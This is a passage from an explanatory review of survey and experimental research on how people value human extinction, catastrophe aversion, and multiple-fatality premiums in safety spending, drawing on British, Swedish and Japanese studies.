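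The city question gives a better reason to doubt the thresholds. A city of one million has about 1/8,000 of the world's population, so someone who counts only deaths and compares expected benefits should have a threshold for extinction that is 1/8,000 of their threshold for the city. Even someone who would put the city first only if the deaths were certain should put extinction first at a chance of about 0.01%. A premium on humanity's survival would lower that further. On these assumptions, a median of 9.5% makes sense only if many people think the certain death of a million people would fall far short of society's top priority. It seems more likely that people use numbers such as 10% or 30% to mean "a serious chance" and adjust them only slightly for the number of lives.

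In Study 4, the researchers gave one group a 10- to 15-minute course on multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. In one exercise, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people, so preparing for it was worth the cost. In this group, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the group to use the method for the remaining questions.

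The course did not affect the thresholds (a median of 20%, against 22% in the control group) or the priority given to extinction, but it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. As a result, 77% of those who took the course had a threshold above their estimate, compared with 61% in the control group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

They suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, that people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or that they may already have been reasoning roughly this way. Another explanation is that the course taught people to multiply but left them to decide how bad extinction would be. Neither intervention gave people a reason to think that extinction is worse than the deaths it causes. In the three-outcome experiments, by contrast, a few sentences about the long-term future changed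 many answers. People's views about how bad extinction is may therefore be easier to change than these two attempts to alter their priorities suggest.

### Do new happy people make the world better?

Valuing humanity's survival far above the lives saved, as Sagan did, makes sense only if it is good for future people to exist. Many philosophers find it intuitive that we should make existing people happy but that creating more happy people is not especially good. Caviola and colleagues call this the intuition of neutrality and tested whether the public shares it.

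In one of their experiments, 369 Americans imagined adding one person to a world. For some the world was empty, and for others it already held 10 billion people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. The new person was either as happy or as unhappy as possible. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. They thought adding a happy person improved the populated world (4.7) and improved the empty world more (5.6). They thought adding an unhappy person made each world worse by about as much as adding a happy person made it better. Only seven people were excluded for finding a question senseless or not knowing how to answer.

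The public therefore seems to reject neutrality, at least for a single extra person and when the question is this simple. It is harder to explain why a happy person matters more in an empty world, like the one extinction would leave. The researchers suggest that people care about average happiness, which one person can completely change in an empty world but barely affects among 10 billion. But people also thought it slightly better to add a person with a neutral life to the empty world (4.25) than to the full one (4.04). Since that person adds no happiness, this might be weak evidence that people value someone existing rather than no one. The difference is small, though, and one person alone in a world is an odd stand-in for humanity.

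These results don't mean that people would multiply the value of one life by Sagan's 500 trillion. In another of the experiments, 402 people compared happy civilizations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 people at a time to 1,000 and, less strongly, 10 million to one million. But they slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion. Their median ideal population was 1.5 million.

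Caviola and colleagues had told participants that there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources, and excluded those who did not accept this. Several participants mentioned overcrowding anyway, so the answers probably reflect some practical worries as well as values. Still, most of Sagan's 500 trillion people come from the ten million years he assumed, not from a large population at any one time. Someone could think a billion people at once is enough and still want humanity to last ten million years.

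### A longer but smaller humanity

In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a smaller humanity that lasts longer and a larger one that ends sooner. In their example, humanity has either one million people at a time for 300,000 years or one billion at a time for 300 years. Both futures contain 300 billion years of life, and the researchers kept the total number of people and their happiness the same. People preferred the smaller, longer-lasting humanity.

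If only the number of good lives mattered, the two futures would be equally good. The researchers conclude that people value humanity's long-term existence in addition to the welfare of the people in it. E would then have at least two parts, one for the lives that extinction prevents and one for the end of humanity itself, so someone could give the prevented lives no weight and still have a positive premium.

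The design comes closer than any other to separating survival from the number of lives, but the summary of the study gives neither the sample size nor the share of people who chose the longer future. The preference could be nearly universal or held by only a small majority. The choice also doesn't measure how many lives people would give up for the longer future. Someone might choose it because it seems a little better when everything else is equal, but refuse to give up even a thousand lives for it.

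The preference for small populations is a more serious problem. People in the other experiment thought that about 1.5 million was ideal for a happy civilization and preferred a billion to 10 billion, so they might prefer a million people to a billion even if both civilizations lasted equally long. Participants in that experiment slightly preferred 10 million people at a time to one million, so a fairer test would compare one million people for 300,000 years with 10 million for 30,000 years. If people still chose the longer future, its smaller population could not be the reason.

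How each future ends could also affect people's choices. If everyone dies suddenly, the shorter future ends with a billion deaths and the longer one with only a million. Someone who cared only about the size of the final catastrophe would also choose the longer future. Researchers could remove this problem by saying that both populations die out peacefully, without anyone dying early.

Coleman and colleagues planned a follow-up study on whether people want humanity to continue because this gives their own lives more meaning. If so, part of their apparent concern for the distant future is concern for people alive today. A parent or a scientist might find their work less worthwhile if they knew that humanity would end in 50 years. But they would lose none of this meaning in a sudden extinction that nobody saw coming, so the extra value placed on humanity's survival would depend on whether people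 knew about the end in advance.

### People who are indifferent to the end or welcome it

People in the Coleman surveys who called extinction good, or neither good nor bad, may have answered that way because they expect too much suffering, so they need not be confused or insincere.

Caviola and colleagues asked people what share of a population would have to be happy for it to be better that the population existed. When the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured, the average answer was about 75%. For mild happiness and unhappiness of exactly equal strength, the average was 62%, though the most common answer was 51%. Someone who requires 75% but expects only 60% of future people to be happy should not regret it if those people never exist, even if they think each happy life is good. They would place a negative premium on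 humanity's survival, while someone who expects far more people to be happy could place a large one on it.

Religion provides a different reason. A third of Americans believe that the world will end in their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers developed a measure of such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then ran a main study with 1,409. Their participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

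Many believers see "the end of the world" and "human extinction" as different events, so the figure of a third is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction this century. In Study 2, Coleman and colleagues defined extinction as an outcome in which no human being will ever live anymore. They note that many religious stories of apocalypse describe a catastrophic but temporary upheaval. A believer who looks forward to the end may expect people to live on in a better world. It would be a mistake to treat this person's answer as a negative extinction premium, because they are not saying that the permanent absence of humans would be good.

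People's expectations of what comes afterwards may also affect how they respond to danger. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. Billet and colleagues found that beliefs about the end predict how people perceive global economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks, how much risk they tolerate and whether they would support extreme action.

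Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses*, goes too far in describing these narratives as dictating whether people want to prevent crises or ignore them, because people who already feel threatened might be drawn to stories about the end. The findings do give another reason to separate how bad people think extinction would be from how much priority they give to preventing it. Two people could agree that the permanent end of humanity would be terrible, but one might see no need to prevent it because they are sure that God would not let it happen.

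### Dividing money among several risks

People might also reveal their concern by how they divide money among several risks. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to imagine directing an organization with $100 million to divide among three projects, each aimed at a different existential risk. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce it. Their task was to minimize the chance that any of the three happened.

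Humanity survives only if it avoids every disaster, so if the risks are independent, its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Let s be the chance of surviving a risk without any spending, and a be how much spending the full budget on that risk would add to s. The best way to divide the budget among the risks depends on s/a, and risks with a low s/a should get the most money. Other things being equal, the risks that humanity is least likely to survive should therefore get more.

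An example with two risks shows why. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one risk and a 50% chance of surviving the other, and every $10 million spent on a risk adds 4 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. With no spending, the chance of surviving both is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Splitting the $100 million evenly raises the separate chances to 40% and 70%, and the overall chance to 28%. The best division gives $87.5 million to the worse risk and $12.5 million to the other, which raises both chances to 55% and the overall chance to about 30%.

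On average, participants divided the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce a lot, but too little to those that humanity had a low chance of surviving. Elga and colleagues then rewrote the problems to emphasize the chance of survival instead of the chance of disaster, and in one version also showed the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. Neither change improved the results. Showing the factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other groups.

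The researchers gave everyone the goal of humanity's survival and a fixed budget, so they tested how well people pursued that goal, not how much they wanted it. People who care a lot about preventing extinction can still make mistakes with multiplication, so these mistakes are not evidence that people care little about it.

Researchers could not infer the premium, E, even from a perfect set of answers. If S is the chance of surviving all three risks, the expected loss from extinction is (1 − S) × (N + E). As long as N + E is positive, making S as large as possible minimizes this loss, whatever the size of E. A person who counts only the eight billion deaths should therefore divide the $100 million in the same way as a person who adds Sagan's 500 trillion. They would disagree about how large the budget should be, but the researchers did not ask about that.

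The experiment does matter for anyone inferring values from real spending. If a government gave little money to the risk that humanity is least likely to survive, an observer might conclude that it does not take extinction seriously, even if its officials had only made the same mistake as the participants. The participants were members of the public, though, and in the experiment each extra dollar achieved as much as the last, which is rarely true in practice. Spreading the money more evenly makes more sense where returns diminish. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that they would not have to compare individual projects.

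## Do people think many deaths at once are worse than the same number separately?

People mostly don't, at least when the deaths number in the hundreds. Given two risks with the same expected deaths, people in most experiments choose the one that might kill many at once over the one that kills fewer people more reliably. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed this research and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results in its table, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

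When people judge extinction to be worse than the same number of individual deaths, they may be reacting to so many deaths happening at once rather than to extinction itself. This explanation is less likely if people generally don't think deaths are worse when they happen together. But nearly all the experiments are about events that humanity would easily survive, and many of the answers depend on wording or on fairness.

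### Measuring how bunched the deaths are

Rheinberger and Treich call one risk more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but its possible death tolls are more spread out. For example, a disease with a 50% chance of killing 20 people and a 50% chance of killing nobody is more catastrophic than one that is certain to kill 10. A disease with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people is more catastrophic still. Their definition does not depend on who dies or on whether the deaths share a cause, a place or a time.

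Their formal definition covers risks with any number of possible outcomes. Let X and Y be two uncertain death tolls with the same average. X is more catastrophic than Y if:

average of g(X) ≥ average of g(Y), for every function g that curves upward

Rheinberger and Treich state this in an equivalent way, using functions that curve downward. Someone who prefers Y is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers X is catastrophe accepting, and someone who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral. So if f(n) is again how bad a person thinks n deaths are, the person is catastrophe averse if f curves upward, catastrophe accepting if it curves downward, and catastrophe neutral if it is a straight line.

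A more catastrophic risk always has a higher variance, but some pairs of risks with different variances cannot be ranked, because two catastrophe-averse people could disagree about which is worse. A catastrophe-averse person cares about the chances of not only the worst outcome but also the second-worst, the third-worst and so on.

### Leaders, families and most of a country

Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the definition with the US President and Vice President, who do not travel together. Suppose both must fly to the same ceremony and each flight crashes with probability p. If they share a plane, both die with probability p and otherwise both live. If they take separate planes, exactly one dies with probability 2p(1 − p), and both die with probability p². The expected number of deaths is 2p either way.

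With a crash risk of 1%, sharing a plane gives a 99% chance that both survive and a 1% chance that both die. Flying separately cuts the chance of losing both to 0.01%, but there is now a 1.98% chance of losing one, and the chance that both survive falls to 98.01%. The expected badness of each plan is:

Together: p × f(2)

Separately: 2p(1 − p) × f(1) + p² × f(2)

Subtracting one from the other gives p(1 − p) × (f(2) − 2f(1)). Sharing a plane is therefore worse only if two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one death.

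The real rule exists because a single crash or attack could leave the country without either leader. Most people would see less need to separate two accountants. The rule protects against a further loss that happens only if both people die, which makes it more like an extinction premium than like catastrophe aversion.

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which it may be better for people to risk dying together than separately. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If each person takes a different plane, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they all take the same plane, there is a 25% chance that they all die and a 75% chance that they all live. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same under both plans. Schelling thought society should encourage the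 family to fly together, because this almost removes the prospect of bereavement.

One can agree with Schelling and still count every death equally. Suppose each survivor's grief is a tenth as bad as a death. Flying separately is then as bad as 1.3 deaths, while flying together is as bad as 1 death in expectation. The family accepts the more catastrophic risk to avoid leaving survivors to grieve.

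Extinction is the extreme case of a shared fate, because nobody would be left to grieve. A catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would leave about 1.6 billion mourners. If each one's grief were again a tenth as bad as a death, it would add the equivalent of 160 million deaths to the first difference in Schubert's experiments and subtract the same amount from the second. The extra weight a person must give extinction to find it uniquely bad would then rise from the equivalent of 4.8 billion deaths to 5.12 billion. This increase is modest, but it grows quickly if grief counts for more.

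The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) imagined three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50% chance that 400 people die, and the certain death of 200. Sunstein would give priority to the risk to 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, because he thinks losing them would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

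Many readers will share this judgment, but it may not be about the deaths alone. A country that lost two-thirds of its people might also lose its government, its hospitals and much of its food supply. Sunstein also worried that in practice the risk to 200 million could get the lowest priority, since people often neglect very unlikely disasters. They could treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero without thinking that 200 million deaths matter any less.

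### Choosing risks for other people

Experimenters usually ask participants to act as a government official choosing between risks to other people. In the simplest design, one option kills a fixed number of people for certain and the other is a gamble with the same expected deaths.

Fischhoff (1983) varied the probabilities and the number of deaths, which ranged from 100 to 100,000. He described the outcomes as lives lost, which he considered the natural way to ask such questions. In every version, at least 70% of participants chose the gamble, accepting a risk of more deaths for a chance that nobody would die.

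In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic and colleagues (1984) asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of common accidents that kill one person or rare accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

Hammerton and colleagues (1982) got the opposite result in *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person in a group of 100 or let all 100 face independent 1-in-100 risks of death. Of 118 participants, 100 approved of the sacrifice. A catastrophe-averse person would choose the sacrifice because it guarantees that no more than one person dies.

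However, the gamble these participants turned down was unlikely to kill many people. With 100 independent risks of 1%, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person dies and a 26% chance that two or more die. The chance of five or more deaths is only about 0.3%. The result also failed to replicate. In *Equity in Social Risk*, Keller and Sarin (1988) put the choice to 53 people, and 42 preferred the gamble. Support for the sacrifice was 85% in one study and about 21% in the other, so small differences in presentation or in the participants may have mattered a great deal.

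Keller and Sarin also tested choices in which neither option had a certain outcome. In one problem, 100 islanders each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease, and there are 3,000 milligrams of serum. A health officer can give everyone 30 milligrams, which lowers each person's risk to 10%. Or the officer can give 60 milligrams to each of the 50 people in the north, which lowers their risk to 5%, and nothing to the 50 in the south. Both plans have 10 expected deaths. All but one of the 53 participants chose to share the serum equally.

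Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal shares produce the more spread-out death toll. For one northerner and one southerner, the chance that both die is 10% × 10%, or 1%, with equal shares and 5% × 15%, or 0.75%, with unequal shares. But across all 100 islanders the difference in spread is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal shares and 2.96 for unequal ones. It is hard to believe that 52 people were responding to such a small difference. They almost certainly thought it unfair to give the south nothing, so the result is evidence of a strong preference for equal chances but reveals very little about how people judge bunched deaths.

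A French study provides the clearest case of catastrophe aversion among the paired gambles. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior public administrators what probability of an accident killing 100 people, or 1,000, would be as bad as a 10% chance of an accident killing 10. Someone who counts every death the same would say 1% for 100 deaths and 0.1% for 1,000. The officials' answers showed strong catastrophe aversion. However, the sample was very small, and Rheinberger and Treich advise caution because the officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. An official might reasonably fear that one accident with 1,000 deaths would end their career, but a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each would not.

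### Estimating the curve

Choices like these show which way f bends but not by how much. To measure the bend, researchers often assume that f(n) = n^γ, where γ (gamma) is a number they estimate from people's answers. A γ of 1 gives a straight line, a higher γ means catastrophe aversion, and a lower one means catastrophe acceptance.

The gamble-tradeoff method estimates γ through a chain of questions. Suppose one safety policy leads to either 10 or 20 deaths, with equal chances. Another leads to either no deaths or some larger number, x₁, also with equal chances. The participant says what x₁ would make the policies equally bad. At that point:

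½f(10) + ½f(20) = ½f(0) + ½f(x₁)

Since f(0) is zero, the step from f(20) to f(x₁) equals f(10). The researcher then replaces the 20 with the participant's answer, x₁, and asks again. The new answer, x₂, is worse than x₁ by the same amount, f(10). After several rounds, the researcher has a series of death tolls equally spaced in badness and can look at how many deaths separate each from the next.

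A person who counts every death the same would answer 30, 40 and 50. With a γ of 0.84, the answers would be about 34, 49 and 65. The gaps widen because it takes more and more deaths to add the same amount of badness. The method works even for people who misjudge probabilities, because the probabilities never change and any distortion affects every step equally. But a careless early answer affects all the later ones.

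*Risk Preferences Regarding Multiple Fatalities* (Abrahamsson and Johansson, 2006) used this method with 87 people in Sweden who had worked in or studied risk and crisis management. The questions covered outcomes from zero to 1,000 deaths, and most participants were catastrophe accepting. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) used it for accidents with up to 100 deaths and also found that most people had a γ below 1. Neither ordinary people nor hazard experts in that study were catastrophe averse. These results are more informative than those from the islanders' serum case, because both options are gambles and nobody gets special treatment.

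The γ of 0.84 comes from another task in Rheinberger's study, in which participants chose between road-safety scenarios that differed in how often fatal accidents happened and how many people died in each, with one to six deaths a year. He then found the γ that best fitted their choices. With a γ of 0.84, an accident that kills six people is as bad as about 4.5 accidents that kill one person each. This effect is mild enough that most people would probably not notice it in their own thinking.

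### Why people accept bunched deaths

The way researchers describe the deaths has a large effect on people's choices. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under one program, 400 people would die. Under the other, there would be a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Given this description, 78% chose the gamble.

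Another group read about the same programs in terms of lives saved. The certain program would save 200 people, and the gamble had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. The possible death tolls were the same for both groups, but the majority choice shifted from catastrophe acceptance to catastrophe aversion. Dozens of later studies have confirmed the pattern.

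Druckman (2001) tried to remove the effect of wording by telling participants that under the certain program 400 people would die and 200 would be saved. In this version 43% chose that program, compared with 68% when he mentioned only lives saved and 23% when he mentioned only deaths. A small majority (57%) therefore accepted the more catastrophic risk under the more balanced wording.

This suggests that experiments that mention only deaths, like Fischhoff's, overstate how willing people are to see deaths bunched together. Participants may just dislike condemning 400 people for certain and want to keep the chance that nobody dies. But this reluctance to accept a certain loss cannot be the whole explanation. When researchers asked London Underground users to compare events that had both happened, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate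 accidents.

Fairness explains some of the other results. Keller and Sarin asked participants which option they preferred and which was fairer, and the two answers matched almost perfectly. But fairness conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. If two people face independent risks that add up to 20%, the chance that both die is highest when each faces 10%. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved more generally that someone who always prefers to even out independent risks has to accept a higher chance of many deaths.

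People may also want everyone to end up in the same position, as Schelling's family does. In experiments with real money, Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against losses that strike individuals independently than against losses that strike everyone together. They seem to have minded a loss less when others shared it. These participants had something at stake, unlike people making hypothetical choices about strangers' lives, but their choices about money are a poor guide to how people feel about dying together.

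The type of danger matters too. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found catastrophe aversion when people considered nuclear accidents that might kill thousands, whereas Rheinberger found catastrophe acceptance for road accidents. Rheinberger and Treich think this contrast is unsurprising because nuclear accidents are rare and dreaded, and people can do little to protect themselves against them, while drivers face the risk of a crash every day and feel they have some control over it. The studies also differed in the number of deaths, so it is unclear how much of the contrast came from dread and how much from scale.

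When Rheinberger questioned the participants in his study afterwards, they gave another reason. They thought the authorities should answer for a series of small accidents, but saw a rare large one as a random event. This is a judgment about how much blame officials deserve, and someone who makes it might still think the large accident was the greater loss.

Slovic and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on the number of deaths can describe how society reacts to accidents, because an accident also signals future trouble. A reactor failure that kills nobody can alarm people more than a train crash that kills dozens, if it suggests that other reactors are unsafe. This argument applies whether γ is above or below 1. Findings about accidents therefore carry over poorly to extinction, which would leave nobody to worry about future trouble.

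Psychic numbing is another possible explanation. People may feel less for each additional victim, which would make f bend downward. Rheinberger and Treich do not claim to know which explanation matters most, but they do rule out the idea that overweighting small probabilities explains these judgments by itself. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they gamble with money. If they did the same in decisions about lives, rare disasters would look worse than they are, which would produce catastrophe aversion. Since most studies find the opposite, either people do not overweight small probabilities in these decisions or something else outweighs the effect.

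### From road accidents to eight billion deaths

An estimate of γ from accidents may not apply to the whole of humanity. If a γ of 0.84 did apply, eight billion deaths at once would be as bad as about 208 million separate deaths, so each would count about 1/38 as much as a separate death. The one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths in Sunstein's example would be only about 11% as bad as the certain death of 200 people.

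The table shows how many separate deaths would be as bad as one event, for several values of γ. These figures are not reliable estimates of what people believe, because at this scale small differences in γ change them enormously.

| γ | Six deaths in one event | 1,000 deaths in one event | Eight billion deaths in one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.2 | 251 | 84 million |
| 0.84 | 4.5 | 331 | 208 million |
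| 0.90 | 5.0 | 501 | 818 million |
| 1.00 | 6 | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| 1.10 | 7.2 | 1,995 | 78 billion |

Two people with γ values of 0.8 and 0.9 would almost agree on how bad it is for a road accident to kill six people, but their judgments of everyone dying would differ by a factor of about ten. A survey would have to measure γ very precisely to tell these people apart, and even then the estimate for extinction would depend on assuming that the same curve continues from six deaths to eight billion.

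There is evidence against that assumption. If f(n) = n^γ, the size of the group at risk should not affect the choice between a certain loss and a gamble. For a group of any size, a two-thirds chance that everyone dies would be (2/3)^(1 − γ) times as bad as the certain death of two-thirds of the group. With a γ of 0.84, the gamble would be about 94% as bad as the certain loss, both for a group of six and for a group of 6,000.

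But people do seem to respond to the size of the group at risk. *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size* (Shimizu and Udagawa, 2011) reports that the psychologist X. T. Wang and colleagues found in several studies that people take greater risks with lives when the group is smaller. This happened whether the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. *Is human life worth peanuts?* (2018) relates the finding to the "peanuts effect", in which people gamble more readily when only a little money is at stake.

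If this pattern holds, catastrophe acceptance weakens as the number of deaths grows, and estimates from small accidents will overstate how strong it is for large disasters. One possible reason is that a group of six is more like Schelling's family, whose members might want to live or die together, than a group of 6,000 strangers is. The trend may not continue to millions or billions of people, though. Fischhoff's participants still chose the gamble at death tolls of up to 100,000.

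Evidence about larger numbers is scarce. Rheinberger and Treich's table lists Sunstein's case of 200 million deaths as an example of catastrophe acceptance, but their text presents it as a thought experiment and gives no sample size or percentage. The next largest toll in the table is Fischhoff's 100,000, or one in every 80,000 people in the world. Nobody seems to have tested similar choices with millions of deaths since their review.

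It isn't clear that people could give meaningful answers if someone did. Olivola and Sagara (2009) showed participants different sets of death tolls before giving them the problem about the disease that threatens 600 people, and found that this changed their choices. They concluded that people judge a death toll partly by comparing it with the tolls they encounter in daily life. People often read about car crashes and sometimes about disasters that kill thousands, but they have never read news of an event that killed everyone, so their sense of how eight billion deaths compare with eight million must come from somewhere else.

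Even if researchers could measure f perfectly at every scale, they could not learn the extinction premium from accidents. In the earlier choice between 80 million certain deaths and a 1% chance that all eight billion people die, a person with a γ of 0.84 and no premium should choose the gamble, because the certain deaths are as bad as about 4.4 million separate ones and the gamble is as bad as about 2.1 million. A premium of 227 million deaths, less than 3% of the number who would die, would make the two options equally bad. With any larger premium, the same person would avoid the gamble and look catastrophe averse, despite accepting bunched deaths in every accident study.

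A γ of 0.84 also lowers the premium needed to find extinction uniquely bad in Schubert's experiments, from 4.8 billion deaths to about 137 million. If people applied their attitude to road accidents to catastrophes of this size, the majority who chose the first difference would have to value humanity's survival much less than it first appears. The more cautious reading is that accident studies don't support the idea that ordinary catastrophe aversion makes people judge extinction harshly, and don't establish how large the premium is.

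## Do people pay more per life to prevent accidents that kill many?

In British and Swedish surveys, most people see no reason to spend more on preventing a death just because it would happen alongside many others. A Japanese survey about nuclear power found a premium of about 60 to 1, but it disappeared when the researchers described the disaster as more likely. Some regulators count every death equally, while others give far more weight to each death in a large accident.

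When people choose between gambles, they may accept a risk of many deaths at once only to keep the chance that nobody dies. Questions about safety spending mostly avoid this problem, because both options prevent the same expected number of deaths.

### How to measure the premium

Suppose a railway can afford one of two schemes. Over the next 25 years, the first would prevent 30 deaths in large accidents and the second would prevent 30 deaths in small ones. In what economists call a matching question, someone who prefers the second scheme says how few deaths it could prevent and still be as good as the first. If they say 20, preventing a death in a large accident is worth 20/30, or 0.67, as much to them as preventing one in a small accident. A ratio above 1 would be a multiple-fatality premium. Economists can turn the ratio into money by multiplying it by an existing value for preventing a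 death, such as the one used for road deaths.

Averaging the answers is harder than it looks. Suppose half of a group values large-accident deaths at twice as much as small-accident deaths, and the other half values them at half as much. The group has no overall preference, but its average ratio is 1.25. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, recommend a different method. It gives a score of 1 to whichever type of death a person values more, and a fraction of 1 to the other. If v(L) and v(S) are the values a person puts on preventing a death in a large and a small accident, the ratio for the group is:

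average of v(L) / max(v(L), v(S)), divided by average of v(S) / max(v(L), v(S))

In the example both averages are 0.75, so the ratio is 1, as it should be.

### Deaths on the London Underground

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for research on how much it should spend on safety. Accidents that killed ten or more people were likely to cause about half of the deaths on the Underground over time, so paying more per life to prevent them would have made a large difference to that spending. The risk to each passenger was too small for people to say sensibly what they would pay to reduce it, so the researchers used matching questions instead.

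They put the questions to 30 discussion groups of people who travelled by both Underground and car. Of the 222 respondents, 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich write that the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but someone who found the two equally bad would also have disagreed. The next question distinguished these views. When offered two schemes that would prevent the same number of deaths, 46% preferred the one that prevented small accidents, 23% preferred the one that prevented large accidents, and 31% thought the schemes equally good.

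The simple average of the answers put the value of preventing a death in a large accident at 0.98 times the value for a small one, and the newer method gives 0.79. These ratios are below 1 partly because respondents doubted whether money could prevent large accidents, since each has a unique and unpredictable cause. The question told them to assume that both schemes would work equally well, but anyone who did not believe this might have chosen the small accidents while still thinking large ones worse. The 0.79 is therefore weak evidence that people care less about deaths that happen together, but better evidence that few people want to pay extra to prevent them.

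People seemed willing to pay more for safety on the Underground than on the roads, with a simple average ratio of 1.51. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of large accidents. Underground passengers have less control than drivers, for example, because they depend on the operator and can't slow down themselves.

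Even this premium shrinks to 1.16 under the newer method, which Jones-Lee and Spackman regard as effectively equal to the value for roads. Multiplying the two ratios gives a rough value for a death in a large Underground accident compared with a death on the road. The result is 1.51 × 0.98, or 1.48, with simple averages, and 1.16 × 0.79, or 0.92, with the newer method. The same answers can therefore support either a premium of almost 50% or a discount of about 8%.

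### Before and after a rail disaster

In two surveys, one before and one after a major rail crash, few people thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. In the first, conducted in 1998, 20% of 130 people in England and Wales thought so. Soon afterwards, a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy news coverage. When the researchers repeated the study with 150 people in the London commuter area, the figure was 23%. The overall value people placed on rail safety relative to road safety rose from 0.83 to 1.00, but the researchers had also deliberately included more regular rail users in the second sample.

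The largest British study, from 2006, collected 1,033 face-to-face interviews and 1,957 online responses. Participants compared programmes that would each prevent ten railway deaths, but from different causes. The table gives the main British ratios, all calculated with the newer method.

| Survey | Death prevented | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Large Underground accident | Small Underground accident | 0.79 |
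| 1994 | Small Underground accident | Road accident | 1.16 |
| 1998 | Rail accident | Road accident | 0.83 |
| 2000 | Rail accident | Road accident | 1.00 |
| 2006 | Large rail collision | Single death in a train accident | 1.18 |
| 2006 | Large fire in a rail tunnel | Single death in a train accident | 1.11 |
| 2006 | Adult trespasser taking a shortcut | Single death in a train accident | 0.41 |
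| 2006 | Drunk passenger who fell from a platform | Single death in a train accident | 0.33 |

The 2006 ratios for large accidents are slightly above 1, but the researchers found no significant premium. The number of people who died together changed the value people placed on preventing a death by less than a fifth. Blame made a much bigger difference, as people valued preventing the death of a responsible passenger about three times as highly as preventing the death of a drunk one.

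### The Swedish public and its officials

Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2013) asked similar questions of 453 members of the Swedish public and 194 administrators, most of whom worked in fire and rescue services. Everyone took the role of a policy-maker choosing between a project that would prevent one large accident and a project that would prevent many small ones. Both would save the same number of lives.

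Members of the public most often chose to prevent the small accidents, and a large share thought the projects equally good. According to Rheinberger and Treich, about 40% of the administrators chose each project and 20% had no preference.

Either training or the nature of the job might explain the difference. A rescue service can handle a hundred car crashes spread over a year more easily than one crash with a hundred victims, so its staff have practical reasons to fear large accidents. Neither group shows a clear majority for preventing large accidents, and the accidents in the questionnaire involved at most 200 deaths. Only a third of the members of the public who were sent the questionnaire returned it, so the exact shares could be inaccurate.

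### Sixty to one in Japan

The evidence for a large premium comes from Itaoka, Saito and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of Risk Characteristics on the Willingness to Pay*. They asked people in the Tokyo area and the city of Gifu to choose between programmes that would reduce deaths from nuclear and fossil-fuel power but raise taxes. Participants read that a nuclear disaster had a 30-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill 4,000 people, an average of 0.12 deaths a year. Air pollution from fossil-fuel power killed 1,000 people every year.

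Households were willing to pay about 500 yen a year to prevent one fossil-fuel death a year. For nuclear power the figure was over 30,000 yen, about 60 times as much. The researchers calculated the nuclear figure from choices about much smaller changes in risk, because the whole nuclear risk was only 0.12 expected deaths a year.

Those choices depended on how many people would die in a disaster, but the probability of the disaster had no significant effect. In the model that treats the two separately, a household would pay about 0.8 yen a year to reduce the death toll of a possible nuclear disaster by one. Because the disaster has a 30-in-a-million chance of happening, one fewer death is only 0.00003 expected deaths. The household would therefore pay about 27,000 yen per expected death, compared with 526 yen to prevent a yearly death from fossil fuels. People seem to have responded to the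 4,000 deaths with little intuition for a probability of 30 in a million.

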